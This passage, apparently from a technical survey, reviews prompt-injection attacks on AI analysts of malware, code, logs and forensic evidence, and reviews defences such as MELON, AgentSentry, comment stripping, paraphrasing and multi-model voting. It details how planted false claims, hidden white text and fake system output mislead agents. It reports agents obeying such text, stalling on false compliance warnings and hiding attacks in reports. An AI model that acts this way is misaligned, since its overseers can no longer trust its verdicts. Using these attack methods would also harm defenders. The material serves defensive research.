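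These gaps are small, and the requests did far better than the stock orders did in the telemetry experiment. The researchers had written each request to suit its case, so fit with the task may matter as much as whether the text gives an order. The gap widened when they added a filter that detects and removes injected text, with requests succeeding in 2.4% of runs and false statements about the situation in 12.1%. The main advantage of false statements may be that they get past filters more often.

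Thornton's false comments sat beside a few dozen lines of code that contradicted them, so the analyst could check them. When a log entry includes a statement that an administrator approved it, the analyst has nothing in the entry to check that statement against. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two results, though no experiment has varied it alone.

The success rate of planted text varies by model. In the refund benchmark, attack success ranged from 11.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% against DeepSeek V3.1. GPT-4.1 resisted poisoned telemetry somewhat better than GPT-4o. But Thornton's weakest reviewer missed almost half the vulnerabilities and was no easier to mislead than the others, so a model's skill at the task is a poor guide to how well it resists planted text.

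The success rate also depends on the form of the answer. The same planted text, an imitation of system output, changed 17% of labels and spoiled 96% of summaries, perhaps because a summary gives the model more freedom to leave things out. Because file size and tuning to the target also affect the rate, a published figure can't predict how another analyst will behave. A security team would learn more by testing its own analyst on the files it usually handles, with planted text written for that analyst.

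### The perception gap

In most of these experiments, a person who saw the planted text would have been suspicious. But in practice the person may never open the file, or may see a different version of it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) calls this a perception gap, meaning that software tools, human examiners and models notice different things in the same evidence. Its examples assume tools that extract text and metadata, an examiner who views documents as they appear on screen, and a model that receives only text.

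| Where the planted text is | Tools | Examiner | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text in a document | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| White text on a white PDF page | Visible | Hidden | Visible |
| A photograph's metadata | Visible | Hidden | Visible if extracted |
| Words inside a picture | Out of reach | Visible | Out of reach |

White text on a white page is the dangerous case because the model reads it but the person reviewing the model's work can't see it on the page. An examiner who reads the extracted text would see it. What reviewers miss therefore depends on the pipeline, so each laboratory has to check its own.

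The researchers demonstrated three attacks on an agent that examined disk images through Autopsy, a forensic program. In the first, the disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note, written like the output of an image classifier, that identified the animals as triceratops. When asked whether any pictures were classified as rhinos, the agent said there were none. In the second, a note led the agent to write a false report of disk corruption into the examiner's own folder. In the third, the agent contacted an outside web address, which could have warned a suspect that the examination had begun.

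Each demonstration was a single live run on gemma-4-12b, a small local model, so there are no success rates. In wider testing, all three attacks also worked on a larger model from the same family, and some worked on three other models. The attacks often failed because the agent never opened the note. Larger models were harder to fool. The second and third attacks also required an examiner to have let the agent write files or use the network, while the first needed only permission to read.

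In the rhinoceros case, by contrast, a human examiner could see what the model could not. The animals were recognisable at a glance, but the connection to Autopsy delivered every file to the model as text, including the photographs. When the researchers gave gemma-4-12b a tool for viewing images, it reported that the note contradicted the photographs. This fix worked for one of the two models they tried.

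Malware pipelines have similar gaps when software cuts a long script or string to fit the model's input, because a person can still read all of it in the original file. Human review of the model's report doesn't close these gaps unless the reviewer also looks at the evidence, including the parts the model did not receive.

### Whether the analyst shows that something is wrong

Attacks that stop the analyst are often easy to see. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false compliance warnings in material that office agents had to process. Each of 51 tasks had a clean version and a version with a warning. Depending on the model, agents completed the clean version but failed the version with the warning in 9.8% to 27.5% of tasks. In the failures Xiao inspected, some agents gave the warning as their reason for stopping. One pointed out that the file's own record read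 "approved" but still obeyed the warning.

A prompt that put caution first made the problem much worse. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 9.8% to 86.3%, although it completed 96% of the clean tasks under both prompts. A security team that responds to planted text by telling its analyst to be more careful could therefore make the analyst easier to stall. Instructing agents to confirm warnings against official records or the content itself raised completion on a smaller set of 15 tasks to 73–100%, from 13–33% under the cautious prompt. The improvement relied on trustworthy records and on source labels that Xiao supplied, and analysts of an unknown program seldom have either.

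An analyst that resists an attack may not mention it. Zhang and colleagues had another model read the records of many of their runs and note how the agents responded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly resisted the planted text in 44.3% of runs and GLM-5 in 25.1%. Sonnet openly identified 43.4% of the attacks it resisted as manipulation, and GLM-5 identified 18.0%. That is about 19% of all the Sonnet runs examined and under 5% of the GLM-5 runs. In most of the other runs, the agent did its job without visibly reacting to the planted text.

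Both models flagged outright requests most often and false statements about the facts least often. False statements are also the kind of text that gets past filters. Repeating the user's request after every tool result, a common defence, reduced the share of runs in which Sonnet followed the planted text from 12.0% to 5.4%. But it also raised the share with no visible reaction from 43.4% to 71.0%, so the agent's records gave defenders fewer signs of an attack.

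A subverted analyst can look more convincing than an honest one. Pasquini and colleagues saw agents add true details that were not in the planted text, such as the exact version of the server software, to the attacker's false diagnosis. Those details made the false report look like the product of a real investigation. In the summaries that Pandey and Bhujang collected, planted text that imitated system output seldom led the model to write an explicit "benign" label. The model more often omitted the attack or described it mildly, so a monitor searching for that label would have missed nearly all the failures.

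Some subverted analysts left clues. GPT-OSS-120B listed the greeting that the disguised program actually prints, then ignored it in its conclusion. For another of the four programs, it explained such leftovers as reused code. The forensic agent's answer about the photographs mentioned the note that had persuaded it. Before contacting the outside address, the same model considered in its reasoning that the note might be an attack, but complied anyway. An examiner who read only the final answer could have missed that suspicion, so a pipeline that records the model's reasoning should also search that reasoning for warnings.

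Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the fields that support any benign verdict. Ordinary software could then check whether an outsider wrote those fields. This check would have exposed the agent that relied on the note about triceratops. It would not help if a subverted model cited genuine evidence but misread it, or left the planted text out of its explanation.

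## Running the analysis again on paraphrased or stripped input

A defender can also look for the influence of planted text without relying on the analyst's explanation. The defender changes the artefact in a way that should not alter the true answer, runs the analysis again and compares the verdicts. For example, deleting comments doesn't change what a script does. If an analyst calls the script benign with its comments and malicious without them, the comments changed the verdict, and the defender should find out why.

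This comparison detects text that influenced the verdict, which is not always an attack. An honest comment can also change the verdict, and should if it explains something the code leaves unclear. Matching verdicts don't prove much either, because planted text may have survived the paraphrasing or stripping.

Paraphrasing rewords the natural language in the artefact but keeps its meaning, which tests whether the verdict depended on exact wording. Stripping removes the natural language, which tests whether the verdict depended on it at all. Masking keeps the artefact but replaces the user's request, which tests whether the model is still doing what the user asked. SmoothLLM, which alters characters at random, and erase-and-check, which deletes tokens, apply the same principle to defend against harmful prompts.

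### Masking the user's task

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed *MELON* for agents that take actions. It runs the agent again with the user's request masked. They reasoned that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the planted text and hardly at all on the user's request, so if the agent proposes the same action without seeing the request, the request probably wasn't the reason for it. MELON made no real difference to the content-only attacks described earlier.

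MELON repeats these steps whenever the agent proposes a tool call:

1. Before the call runs, MELON copies everything that tools have returned so far into one block of text.
2. It gives the block to the same model with a neutral request, such as to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. It stores any tool calls that the model proposes in this masked run, along with those from earlier steps.
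4. It compares the agent's real proposal with every stored call, and stops the agent if any pair scores above 0.8 for similarity of meaning.

MELON keeps the masked run's earlier tool calls because that run has no user task to do first and often reaches the planted task before the real run does. The masked run normally calls no tools when the document is harmless, so a match between the two runs' calls is good evidence of an attack.

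Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging agents with 629 attack cases. On GPT-4o, the most effective of four attacks succeeded in 51.0% of cases with no defence and in 0.95% with MELON. With MELON, the agent completed 68.0% of its tasks when nobody was attacking, down from 80.4%, and needed about twice as many model calls. MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website, which Zhu and colleagues regard as a real security risk.

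The paper's full title calls the defence "provable". The proof covers a version that uses *n* different neutral requests and averages their similarity scores. If attacks score *μ* on average and the alarm threshold is *θ*, the chance of a miss is at most exp(−2*n*(*μ* − *θ*)²). With 100 requests, an average of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, that limit is about 0.03%. But the formula assumes that *μ* is above *θ* and that the runs err independently, although they all use the same model and the same planted text. If an attacker gets the average below the threshold, every extra run makes a miss more likely.

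### Why verdicts are harder to compare than actions

MELON doesn't carry over directly to an AI analyst, because an honest verdict is supposed to depend on the file. Something is wrong if a payment agent would make a transfer because of a document alone, but a malware analyst's conclusion should follow from the file alone. A masked run on a harmless calculator program would probably describe it as harmless, and so would the real run, so the two would match with no attacker involved.

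The form of the answer also affects how reliably two runs can be compared. Two runs will often agree on a verdict by chance because it has only a few possible values, while two honest written reports on the same file will differ in wording. When Zhu and colleagues compared the agent's complete responses instead of only its tool calls, the success rate of the strongest attack rose from 0.95% to 17.33%, because two runs could make the same forbidden call and describe it differently. A pipeline that compares analysts' reports should therefore require a fixed format, perhaps a label and a list of observed behaviours.

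Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed on three models. Of these, 73% achieved their aim through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. A false pass also achieves its aim through the written answer.

To check a verdict, then, the defender has to keep the question and change the file.

### AgentSentry's four replays

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes both the request and the data. The system saves the agent's state each time a tool returns something, then replays the next step under up to four conditions. It does not carry out any actions the agent proposes during a replay.

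| Replay | Request | Data from tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The user's | As received |
| Masked | A probe | As received |
| Masked and cleaned | The probe | Cleaned |
| Original and cleaned | The user's | Cleaned |

The probe has the model check whether the data contains passages meant to control the agent. If so, the model must quote those passages and name the action they call for. Ordinary software then finds and deletes the passages to produce the cleaned data.

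The main score compares the two replays that keep the user's request:

influence = share of original replays that propose the action − share of cleaned replays that propose it

A positive score means the agent drops the action once the quoted passages are gone. AgentSentry raises an alarm if this score is positive and the action named under the probe also disappears after cleaning. Two other rules check for influence that grows over three steps or takes effect later. After an alarm, the agent continues its task with the cleaned data.

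In one test case, a calendar entry contained a planted instruction to forward the user's unread email. The agent first looked up a contact and created the lunch event the user wanted, and it proposed both actions even when the software removed the instruction from its data. It then proposed reading the unread email, but only when the instruction was present, so AgentSentry raised an alarm and the agent finished without reading or forwarding the email.

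With AgentSentry in place, none of 949 attacks on a larger version of AgentDojo succeeded against any of the three models tested. For each model, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39% on similar cases. AgentSentry intervened on 2–5% of harmless tasks. In the same tests, MELON let through 1–2% of attacks and intervened on 14–24% of harmless tasks, a much higher false alarm rate than its own paper reported. AgentSentry increased the average time for harmless tasks from 17 seconds to 38. In longer workflows, where planted text could take effect many steps after the agent read it, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry.

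An AI analyst could use the same score with a verdict of "benign" in place of the action. But the cleaning step deletes only passages that the model recognises as attempts to control it, and the probe deliberately leaves out ordinary factual claims. If the model quotes nothing for deletion, the original and cleaned replays are identical. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tried attacks designed to defeat AgentSentry. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two also worked against AgentSentry, and both supplied a false recipient as ordinary-looking data. The researchers acknowledge that replay can't establish whether a plausible value is true.

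When an agent chooses an unexpected tool, Wang, Gu and colleagues (*ActGuard*, 2026) hide each suspect passage in turn and measure how far the model's preference for that tool falls. They also point out that a call to an expected tool can carry a manipulated argument, such as a false address.

A malware team could borrow the method by hiding each comment or string and measuring how far the probability of "benign" falls. That could expose a false claim even if no model recognised it as manipulation. But if two comments make the same claim, the method can miss both, because hiding either one changes little. Wang and colleagues merge near-duplicate passages to reduce this problem. They also test only the five passages most relevant to the action, which saves time but might leave out the one that matters in a program with thousands of strings. In ActGuard's last step, a model checks whether the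 passages contain injected instructions, so ActGuard as it stands would probably miss a false claim.

### Four defences for vulnerability detectors

In *Adaptive Agentic Attacks on LLM-Based Vulnerability Detectors*, mentioned earlier, Wu and Nita-Rotaru directly tested defences against false claims. Their attack tool, ALIBI (unrelated to the malware experiment of the same name by Choi and colleagues), plants comments that falsely explain why vulnerable code is safe, and revises them in response to the detector's explanations.

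Wu and Nita-Rotaru attacked four vulnerability detectors using 125 C and C++ functions that could crash by following a null pointer. OpenVul and VulnLLM-R are small models trained to detect vulnerabilities. Vul-RAG uses GPT-4o-mini and looks up similar past vulnerabilities, while VulTrial has several GPT-4o agents debate each case. A simple fixed comment fooled the detectors in only 2.6–17.3% of cases, but the revised comments fooled them in over 90%. The table gives the attack's success rate under each defence, counting only vulnerabilities that the detector had found before the comments were added.

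| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Code-first reasoning | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100.0% |
| Separate reading of stripped code | 49.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
| Filter for unverifiable comments | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The last row comes from an easier test. The attacker could revise its comments over five rounds against each of the other defences, but the researchers tested the filter by reusing comments from earlier attacks and measuring how many got past it.

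The warning told the detector to treat every comment as untrusted and judge only the code. Detectors often cited this policy and then accepted the false claim. VulnLLM-R spent extra reasoning on whether the comment was justified, then agreed with it. Code-first reasoning required the detector to reach a verdict from the code alone and change it only if it found a real mistake. But the comments were still in the model's input throughout, and this defence did little better.

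For the separate reading, another model call analysed the code without its comments, and the detector then received that analysis together with the commented code. VulnLLM-R followed the analysis every time. VulTrial usually abandoned it, because its later agents are meant to challenge earlier findings and the planted comments gave them an argument. Vul-RAG ran a new search for past cases, which could bring in evidence that overrode the analysis. Comments can also change what that search returns. In half of the successful attacks on the undefended Vul-RAG, they had displaced the past case that led to its original finding. A pipeline should therefore strip comments from the code before any search that supplies the analyst with evidence.

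A simpler way to use the stripped reading is to have ordinary software compare the two verdicts and flag every change from "vulnerable" to "safe". All the counted attacks were on code that the detector had judged correctly without the planted comments. The rule should therefore catch nearly every successful attack, including those on VulTrial, because no model could dismiss the disagreement. Wu and Nita-Rotaru didn't test this rule, and their benchmark can't show how many false alarms it would raise, since all 125 functions are vulnerable.

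The filter is a separate model that deletes every comment it can't verify from the visible code. Its results are by far the best in the table, but an attacker who knew about it could revise comments until they passed, and the filter has to read the attacker's text too. It would presumably also delete many honest comments, since it can't verify even true statements about code in another file.

### How much a second reading catches

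Suppose an analyst passes 5% of malicious files without planted text and 40% of those with it. Out of 1,000 malicious files with planted text, 400 get through. The defender then adds a second reading and flags any file judged malicious on that reading.

| Second reading | False passes exposed | False passes left |
|---|---|---|
| Stripped, independent errors | 380 | 20 |
| Stripped, same difficult files missed | 350 | 50 |
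| Paraphrased with the claim intact, independent errors | 240 | 160 |
| Paraphrased with the claim intact, same files missed | 0 | 400 |

A stripped reading has the ordinary 5% error rate, so it would expose 95% of the false passes if its errors were independent of the first reading's. That figure is a little optimistic, because the analyst would have wrongly passed about 50 of the 1,000 files even without planted text, and the stripped reading may well miss the same 50, in which case it would expose 87.5%.

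If a paraphrase keeps the false claim, the error rate stays at 40%. The second run then exposes 60% of the false passes if its errors are independent of the first run's, but almost none if both runs fail on the same files. Shared errors are more realistic, because the same model is judging the same claim in different words. Repeating the analysis on unchanged input has the same weakness. OpenVul already takes a majority vote over eight runs, and the planted comments still reversed 97% of its correct verdicts.

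The second reading also raises false alarms, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. In the earlier example, 10 of the 10,000 files a day contain planted text. If those 10 are malicious, the rest are harmless, and each reading wrongly calls 2% of harmless files malicious at random, about 196 harmless files a day will pass the full reading and fail the stripped one. The comparison also catches 3.8 of the 4 false passes expected among the attacked files, so only about one alarm in fifty is real.

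The pipeline can remove most of these false alarms with few extra readings. It can read the stripped version of each flagged file twice more and keep the alarm only if at least two of the three stripped readings return "malicious". That adds 400 readings a day to the existing 20,000. It leaves about 8 false alarms and almost all of the 3.8 real ones, so roughly one alarm in three is real.

But repeating the reading only removes random disagreement. If 1% of harmless files consistently look malicious without their comments, about 100 false alarms a day will remain however many times the pipeline repeats it. A security team can measure this rate by running both readings on harmless files from its own archive.

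Published results give some idea of how much the output varies at random. Wu and Nita-Rotaru report two counts of the vulnerabilities each detector found in their 125 functions without planted comments. VulTrial found 105 in one count and 98 in the other, and the other three detectors' totals differed by between one and four, apparently because of variation between runs. More individual verdicts could have changed than these totals show, since a new miss and a new detection cancel out.

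### Whether to remove comments

Cloudflare recommends removing comments automatically before analysis, and calls this a trivial but highly effective defence. It also recommends replacing variable names with neutral ones, because a friendly name may lead a model to treat a variable as safe. Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject removing all comments, arguing that comments help models find vulnerabilities.

Neither side offers a direct test. Cloudflare's experiment shows how its models did before the researchers added comments, which is a fair guide to the performance that removing them would restore, but the report gives no results for scripts stripped of all comments. Wu and Nita-Rotaru rely on two earlier works whose titles suggest they are about detection systems that build or add comments to help the model. That would support having defenders write their own comments more than it would support trusting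 the ones that came with the code. Thornton found a small drop in detection after stripping, but it could have been chance.

The two recommendations also concern different tasks. Cloudflare examines scripts from customers it has no reason to trust, and someone who writes an abusive script is unlikely to document it honestly. Wu and Nita-Rotaru study code review, where most contributors are honest and a comment may record something that isn't visible in the code, such as a guarantee that every caller has already checked a value. Without that comment, a reviewer might report a vulnerability that doesn't exist.

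A pipeline that reads each file twice, once in full and once with the comments stripped, can use honest comments and still check its result without them. A pipeline that reads each file only once has to give up one of these benefits. The deleted comments are still worth searching, because they may be the clearest evidence of an attack. In Cloudflare's experiment, large numbers of planted comments made some models more likely to call a script malicious, and an analyst that saw only stripped code would miss that clue.

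Stripping must also be accurate. If a tool misidentifies the end of a comment, it could delete working code, and an attacker could exploit that to hide harmful code from the analysis of the stripped input. The tool should use a parser for the language rather than search for comment markers.

### Text that a pipeline cannot strip

Text planted in a compiled program is usually in its strings, but some strings, such as the address the program contacts or the command it runs, are among the best evidence an analyst has. Deleting all the strings could make an obviously malicious program look ambiguous, and analysis of the stripped input would no longer have the low error rate that the worked example assumes.

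A pipeline can instead keep strings that fit a strict format, such as web addresses and file paths, and replace longer prose with a label that gives its length and location. Pasquini and colleagues used a similar filter on logs. An attacker can still put a few words into a file path, and the filter can remove prose that the analyst needs to see. For example, a ransom note is strong evidence of ransomware, and a fake login page is harmful mainly because of what it tells the victim.

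Names raise a similar problem. Cloudflare suggests having software rename a program's own functions and variables, which doesn't change what the program does. The software has to keep the names of functions imported from the operating system, because the analyst uses them to work out whether the program can read the keyboard or encrypt files. Keeping them is fairly safe, since an attacker has much less freedom in choosing those names.

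With logs and seized documents, stripping out natural language may leave nothing to analyse. In an email from a suspect's disk, for example, the text is the evidence. The pipeline could instead repeat the analysis with one document hidden at a time to test whether the conclusion changes. A conclusion that depends on a single document may still be sound, but the test identifies which document the examiner should read personally.

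Nor does stripping deal with harmful code buried in a mass of legitimate code, because the legitimate code stays in the file.

### When paraphrasing works

If a pipeline can't remove the text, it can still reword it. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. *Security of Deep Research Agents* cites a paper on product rankings as showing that paraphrasing, among other defences, detects no manipulation by meaning (zero recall). That claim is out of date, because the current version of the cited paper reports something quite different.

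In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested text that sellers might add to a listing to make a language model rank their product higher. In a set of 240 attacks, 105 lifted the product into the top three. When a model paraphrased every listing in neutral language before the ranking, 98 of those 105 failed. The paraphrasing also pushed 43 of 1,078 honest listings out of the top three.

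The attacks in that test were long sales arguments, and a neutral paraphrase removes much of what makes a sales argument persuasive. The researchers also tried shorter manipulations, such as invented quotations and statistics. Paraphrasing undid 35 of the 51 that succeeded (69%). It also undid 30 of the 44 cases (68%) in which a listing had reached the top three after a legitimate improvement in style. Because the two rates were nearly the same, a changed result after paraphrasing did not indicate whether those listings were manipulative.

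Work on AI peer review points to the same problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that superficially rewording an abstract can manipulate an AI review without changing the science. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes an automated search for wording that raises a paper's scores. Paraphrasing the submission again partly undid the gain, presumably because it replaced the wording the attacker had selected. But if wording alone can change a score, paraphrasing can also change the score of a paper that nobody manipulated, and a check that compared scores before and after paraphrasing would raise a false alarm.

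Paraphrasing should work best when an attack depends on style, like Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning, which mostly failed once they had reworded it. Text that imitates a decompiler or a log system may also fail when reworded, although nobody seems to have tested this. An accurate paraphrase would not remove a plain false claim, such as a statement that an administrator approved a login.

The paraphraser is usually a language model as well, so the planted text can manipulate it before the analyst sees the input. It might follow an injected instruction, or leave out a suspicious detail that the planted text describes as harmless. Ordinary software can check that every address, command and number in the original also appears in the paraphrase, and send the file to a person if any are missing.

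## Comparing several models that saw different parts of the material

A pipeline can also give the artefact to several readers and treat disagreement between them as a warning. The readers can be different models that all read the same text, but then the planted text reaches all of them, and the comparison helps only if they react to it differently. Alternatively, each reader can see only certain parts of the artefact. Some readers then never see the planted text, so it can't influence them however persuasive it is.

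### Dividing an artefact between readers

For a Windows program, one model could get the decompiled code, with neutral names and every string replaced by a label. A second could get only the strings and metadata, and a third only the record of what the program did in an isolated environment. A string that falsely describes the program as a backup tool would then reach only the second model. The first might still report that the program records keystrokes, and the mismatch would raise an alarm.

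The division is rarely complete, because some text turns up in more than one place.

| Planted text | Code reader | Strings reader | Execution reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| String the program never uses | Hidden | Visible | Hidden |
| String the program writes to a file as it runs | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Name of a function | Hidden if renamed | Usually visible | Hidden |
| Command the program assembles as it runs | Hidden | Fragments at most | Visible |

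If the model that read the strings and the model that read the execution record agree, they may both be relying on the same planted string. An attacker who knows how the material was divided can also plant separate text for each model. The model that read the code is the hardest to manipulate, because the attacker can influence it only through the code.

Each model has less evidence when it sees only part of the material. A list of strings seldom proves that a program is malicious, and code without its strings may not reveal which address the program contacts. Models that have not been subverted will therefore often disagree if the pipeline requires a full verdict from each of them. It could instead request only what each model can determine from its part, such as the program's stated purpose, the capabilities in its code or the files it changed. Ordinary software can then check the answers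 for conflicts.

The readers should not see each other's reports, because a report can carry a planted claim to a reader that never saw the original text. VulTrial, the vulnerability detector whose agents debate each case, shows the risk of sharing them. In 70% of Wu and Nita-Rotaru's successful attacks on it, the false comment convinced the agent assigned to find vulnerabilities. In the other 30%, that agent objected, but the agent assigned to defend the code repeated the comment's claim and the review board accepted it. The agents had different roles but all used the same model, and the false claim reached the whole panel.

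A pipeline that asks another model to settle each disagreement has a similar weakness if that model reads the whole artefact, because the planted text could influence that model too. It would be safer to send the disagreement to a person, along with the parts each of the original models saw.

### What a vote can achieve

Suppose planted text fools each of three models 30% of the time, and each model wrongly labels 5% of clean files malicious. The pipeline can use the majority verdict, or it can raise an alarm whenever any model returns "malicious".

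| Rule | False passes if models fail independently | False passes if models fail together | False alarms on clean files, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 30% | 0.7% |
| Alarm on any "malicious" verdict | 2.7% | 30% | 14.3% |

If the models fail independently, the chance that the text fools all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The chance that it fools exactly two is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 18.9%, so a majority vote fails 21.6% of the time. That is a weak defence even under ideal conditions. Acting on any dissent is much stronger because it fails only when all three are fooled, but it also raises a false alarm whenever at least one model misjudges a clean file, which has a chance of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. In the earlier example of 10,000 files a day, 10 of them with planted text, that would mean about 1,425 false alarms and fewer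 than 10 real ones.

Majority voting is harmful when an attack fools each model more than half the time, as Wu and Nita-Rotaru's revised comments did. If an attack independently fooled each of three models 90% of the time, it would fool the majority 97.2% of the time.

Real models fall somewhere between fully independent and identical. Suppose a fifth of the attacked files contain text that fools every model, and the text in the rest fools each model independently 12.5% of the time. Each model still fails on 30% of the files overall, as before. But all three fail together on 20.2%, compared with 2.7% under independence, and adding more models could never bring that figure below 20%. A defender therefore needs to measure how often the models fail together, which can't be calculated from their individual failure rates alone.

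### Whether models make the same mistakes

Long before language models, software engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently, using 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification. More than one program failed on 1,255 of a million test inputs, far more than independence would predict, and eight programs failed at once on two of those inputs. The students had worked separately, so the most likely explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

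Language models share much more than those students did, including a lot of their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models from one leaderboard on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

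Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 to 7 percentage points after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A security team that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two that tend to make the same errors.

These figures don't translate directly into verdicts on malware. A malicious file has only one seriously wrong verdict, "benign", so two models that both make that mistake always agree. What matters is how often they make it on the same files. A measure called error consistency captures this:

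*k* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree on a file when both are right or both are wrong. If each model fails on a share *p* of the attacked files, both fail on a share *p*² + *kp*(1 − *p*). Here *k* measures agreement beyond chance, and it is 0 when the models' failures are independent and 1 when they fail on the same files. With *p* at 30%, both fail on 9% of files when *k* is 0, 19.5% when it is 0.5 and 30% when it is 1. A security team could estimate *k* by adding planted text to malware from its own archive and running both models on it.

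In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to account for which wrong answer a model chose and how confident it was. They sorted 130 models into groups of similar accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups. They also had nine models judge other models' answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. This is another reason for a second analyst to examine the artefact itself instead of reviewing the first analyst's report.

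*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, suggests that shared errors remain common. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14% of them. Flagging every disagreement would have caught these cases, but would not have shown which model was right.

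These three studies measured ordinary errors on exam-style questions. Planted text might cause more shared failures than a hard question does, because an attacker can choose text that works on several models.

### Attacks that carry over between models

The largest test of this comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final answer. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

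How often an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, and the 44 attacks that had beaten it worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked between 25% and 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models.

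Forty-four is a small number, and participants could adapt a successful attack for another model, which may have inflated the transfer rates. But many attacks also failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had originally beaten, so some failures to transfer were probably due to chance. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, while many that worked on weaker models failed on GPT-5. Attacks still transfer between newer models. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Climbing the Hill* that an attack model trained against GPT-5.6 Terra also succeeded against six other frontier models.

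Correlated failures make a panel of models much weaker than it would be if the models failed independently. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of fooling the strongest of three models and a 30% chance of fooling each of the others. If failures were independent, it would fool all three 0.45% of the time. If an attack that fools the strongest model has a 70% chance of fooling each of the others, it fools all three 2.45% of the time. In that case, adding the two weaker models only about halves the failure rate of using the strongest model alone.

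These experiments tested injected instructions that cause actions, and false claims about malware may transfer differently between models. The limited evidence is mixed. In Choi and colleagues' test, a false product description misled Gemini 2.5 Pro but never got a "benign" verdict from the two other models, so comparing the three should have exposed Gemini's false passes. That text was fixed in advance, however. Crawford and colleagues instead tuned four disguised programs on one small model, and all four also misled a much larger one.

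Wu and Nita-Rotaru's four detectors differed widely in design, and all of them accepted false claims that they couldn't check against the visible code. An attacker could look for this shared weakness. But the attack tool tuned its comments to each detector separately, so the results don't show whether one comment would fool all four.

### RobustRAG's certificate

Splitting exposure can sometimes give a mathematical guarantee. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, developed the best-known example, RobustRAG, for systems that answer questions from passages found by a search engine. An attacker may have written some of those passages. RobustRAG works as follows when the question has a fixed set of possible answers:

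1. It divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, by default with one passage in each.
2. The model answers the question once for each group, without seeing the others, and may reply that it doesn't know.
3. Ordinary software counts the answers and returns the most common one.

A malicious passage can change only the answer from its own group. An attacker who can insert *m* passages can add at most *m* votes to the runner-up, so the result is safe whenever the leading answer is more than *m* votes ahead among the untouched passages. With ten passages, one of them malicious, a 6–3 split among the other nine is safe, but a 5–4 split is not, because the attacker could force a tie.

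Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" mean the same thing. For these, RobustRAG can extract the keywords from each isolated answer, keep only those that appear in enough answers, and have the model write a final answer from those keywords without seeing the passages again.

Using two small models from 2023, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 69–71% of a set of multiple-choice questions when one of ten passages was malicious. Without an attack, the same models answered 78–81% correctly. For short free-text answers, the guaranteed share was only 26–38%. Unlike an ordinary success rate, these guarantees hold even if the attacker knows the whole system and can write anything in the malicious passage. However, the percentages were calculated on a test set with known answers, and a defender doesn't have the correct answer to a new question.

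The guarantee also requires useful honest passages to outnumber malicious ones. In another test on short answers, guaranteed accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person couldn't answer reliably from such a mix without outside knowledge.

Later systems use more of the information in the passages but still need some limit on the share of passages the attacker controls. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each document alone, then uses a smaller model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of documents with no contradictions, and breaks ties in favour of those that the search engine ranked higher. Its main theorem shows that if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction detector seldom errs, the chance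 of keeping a malicious document shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows.

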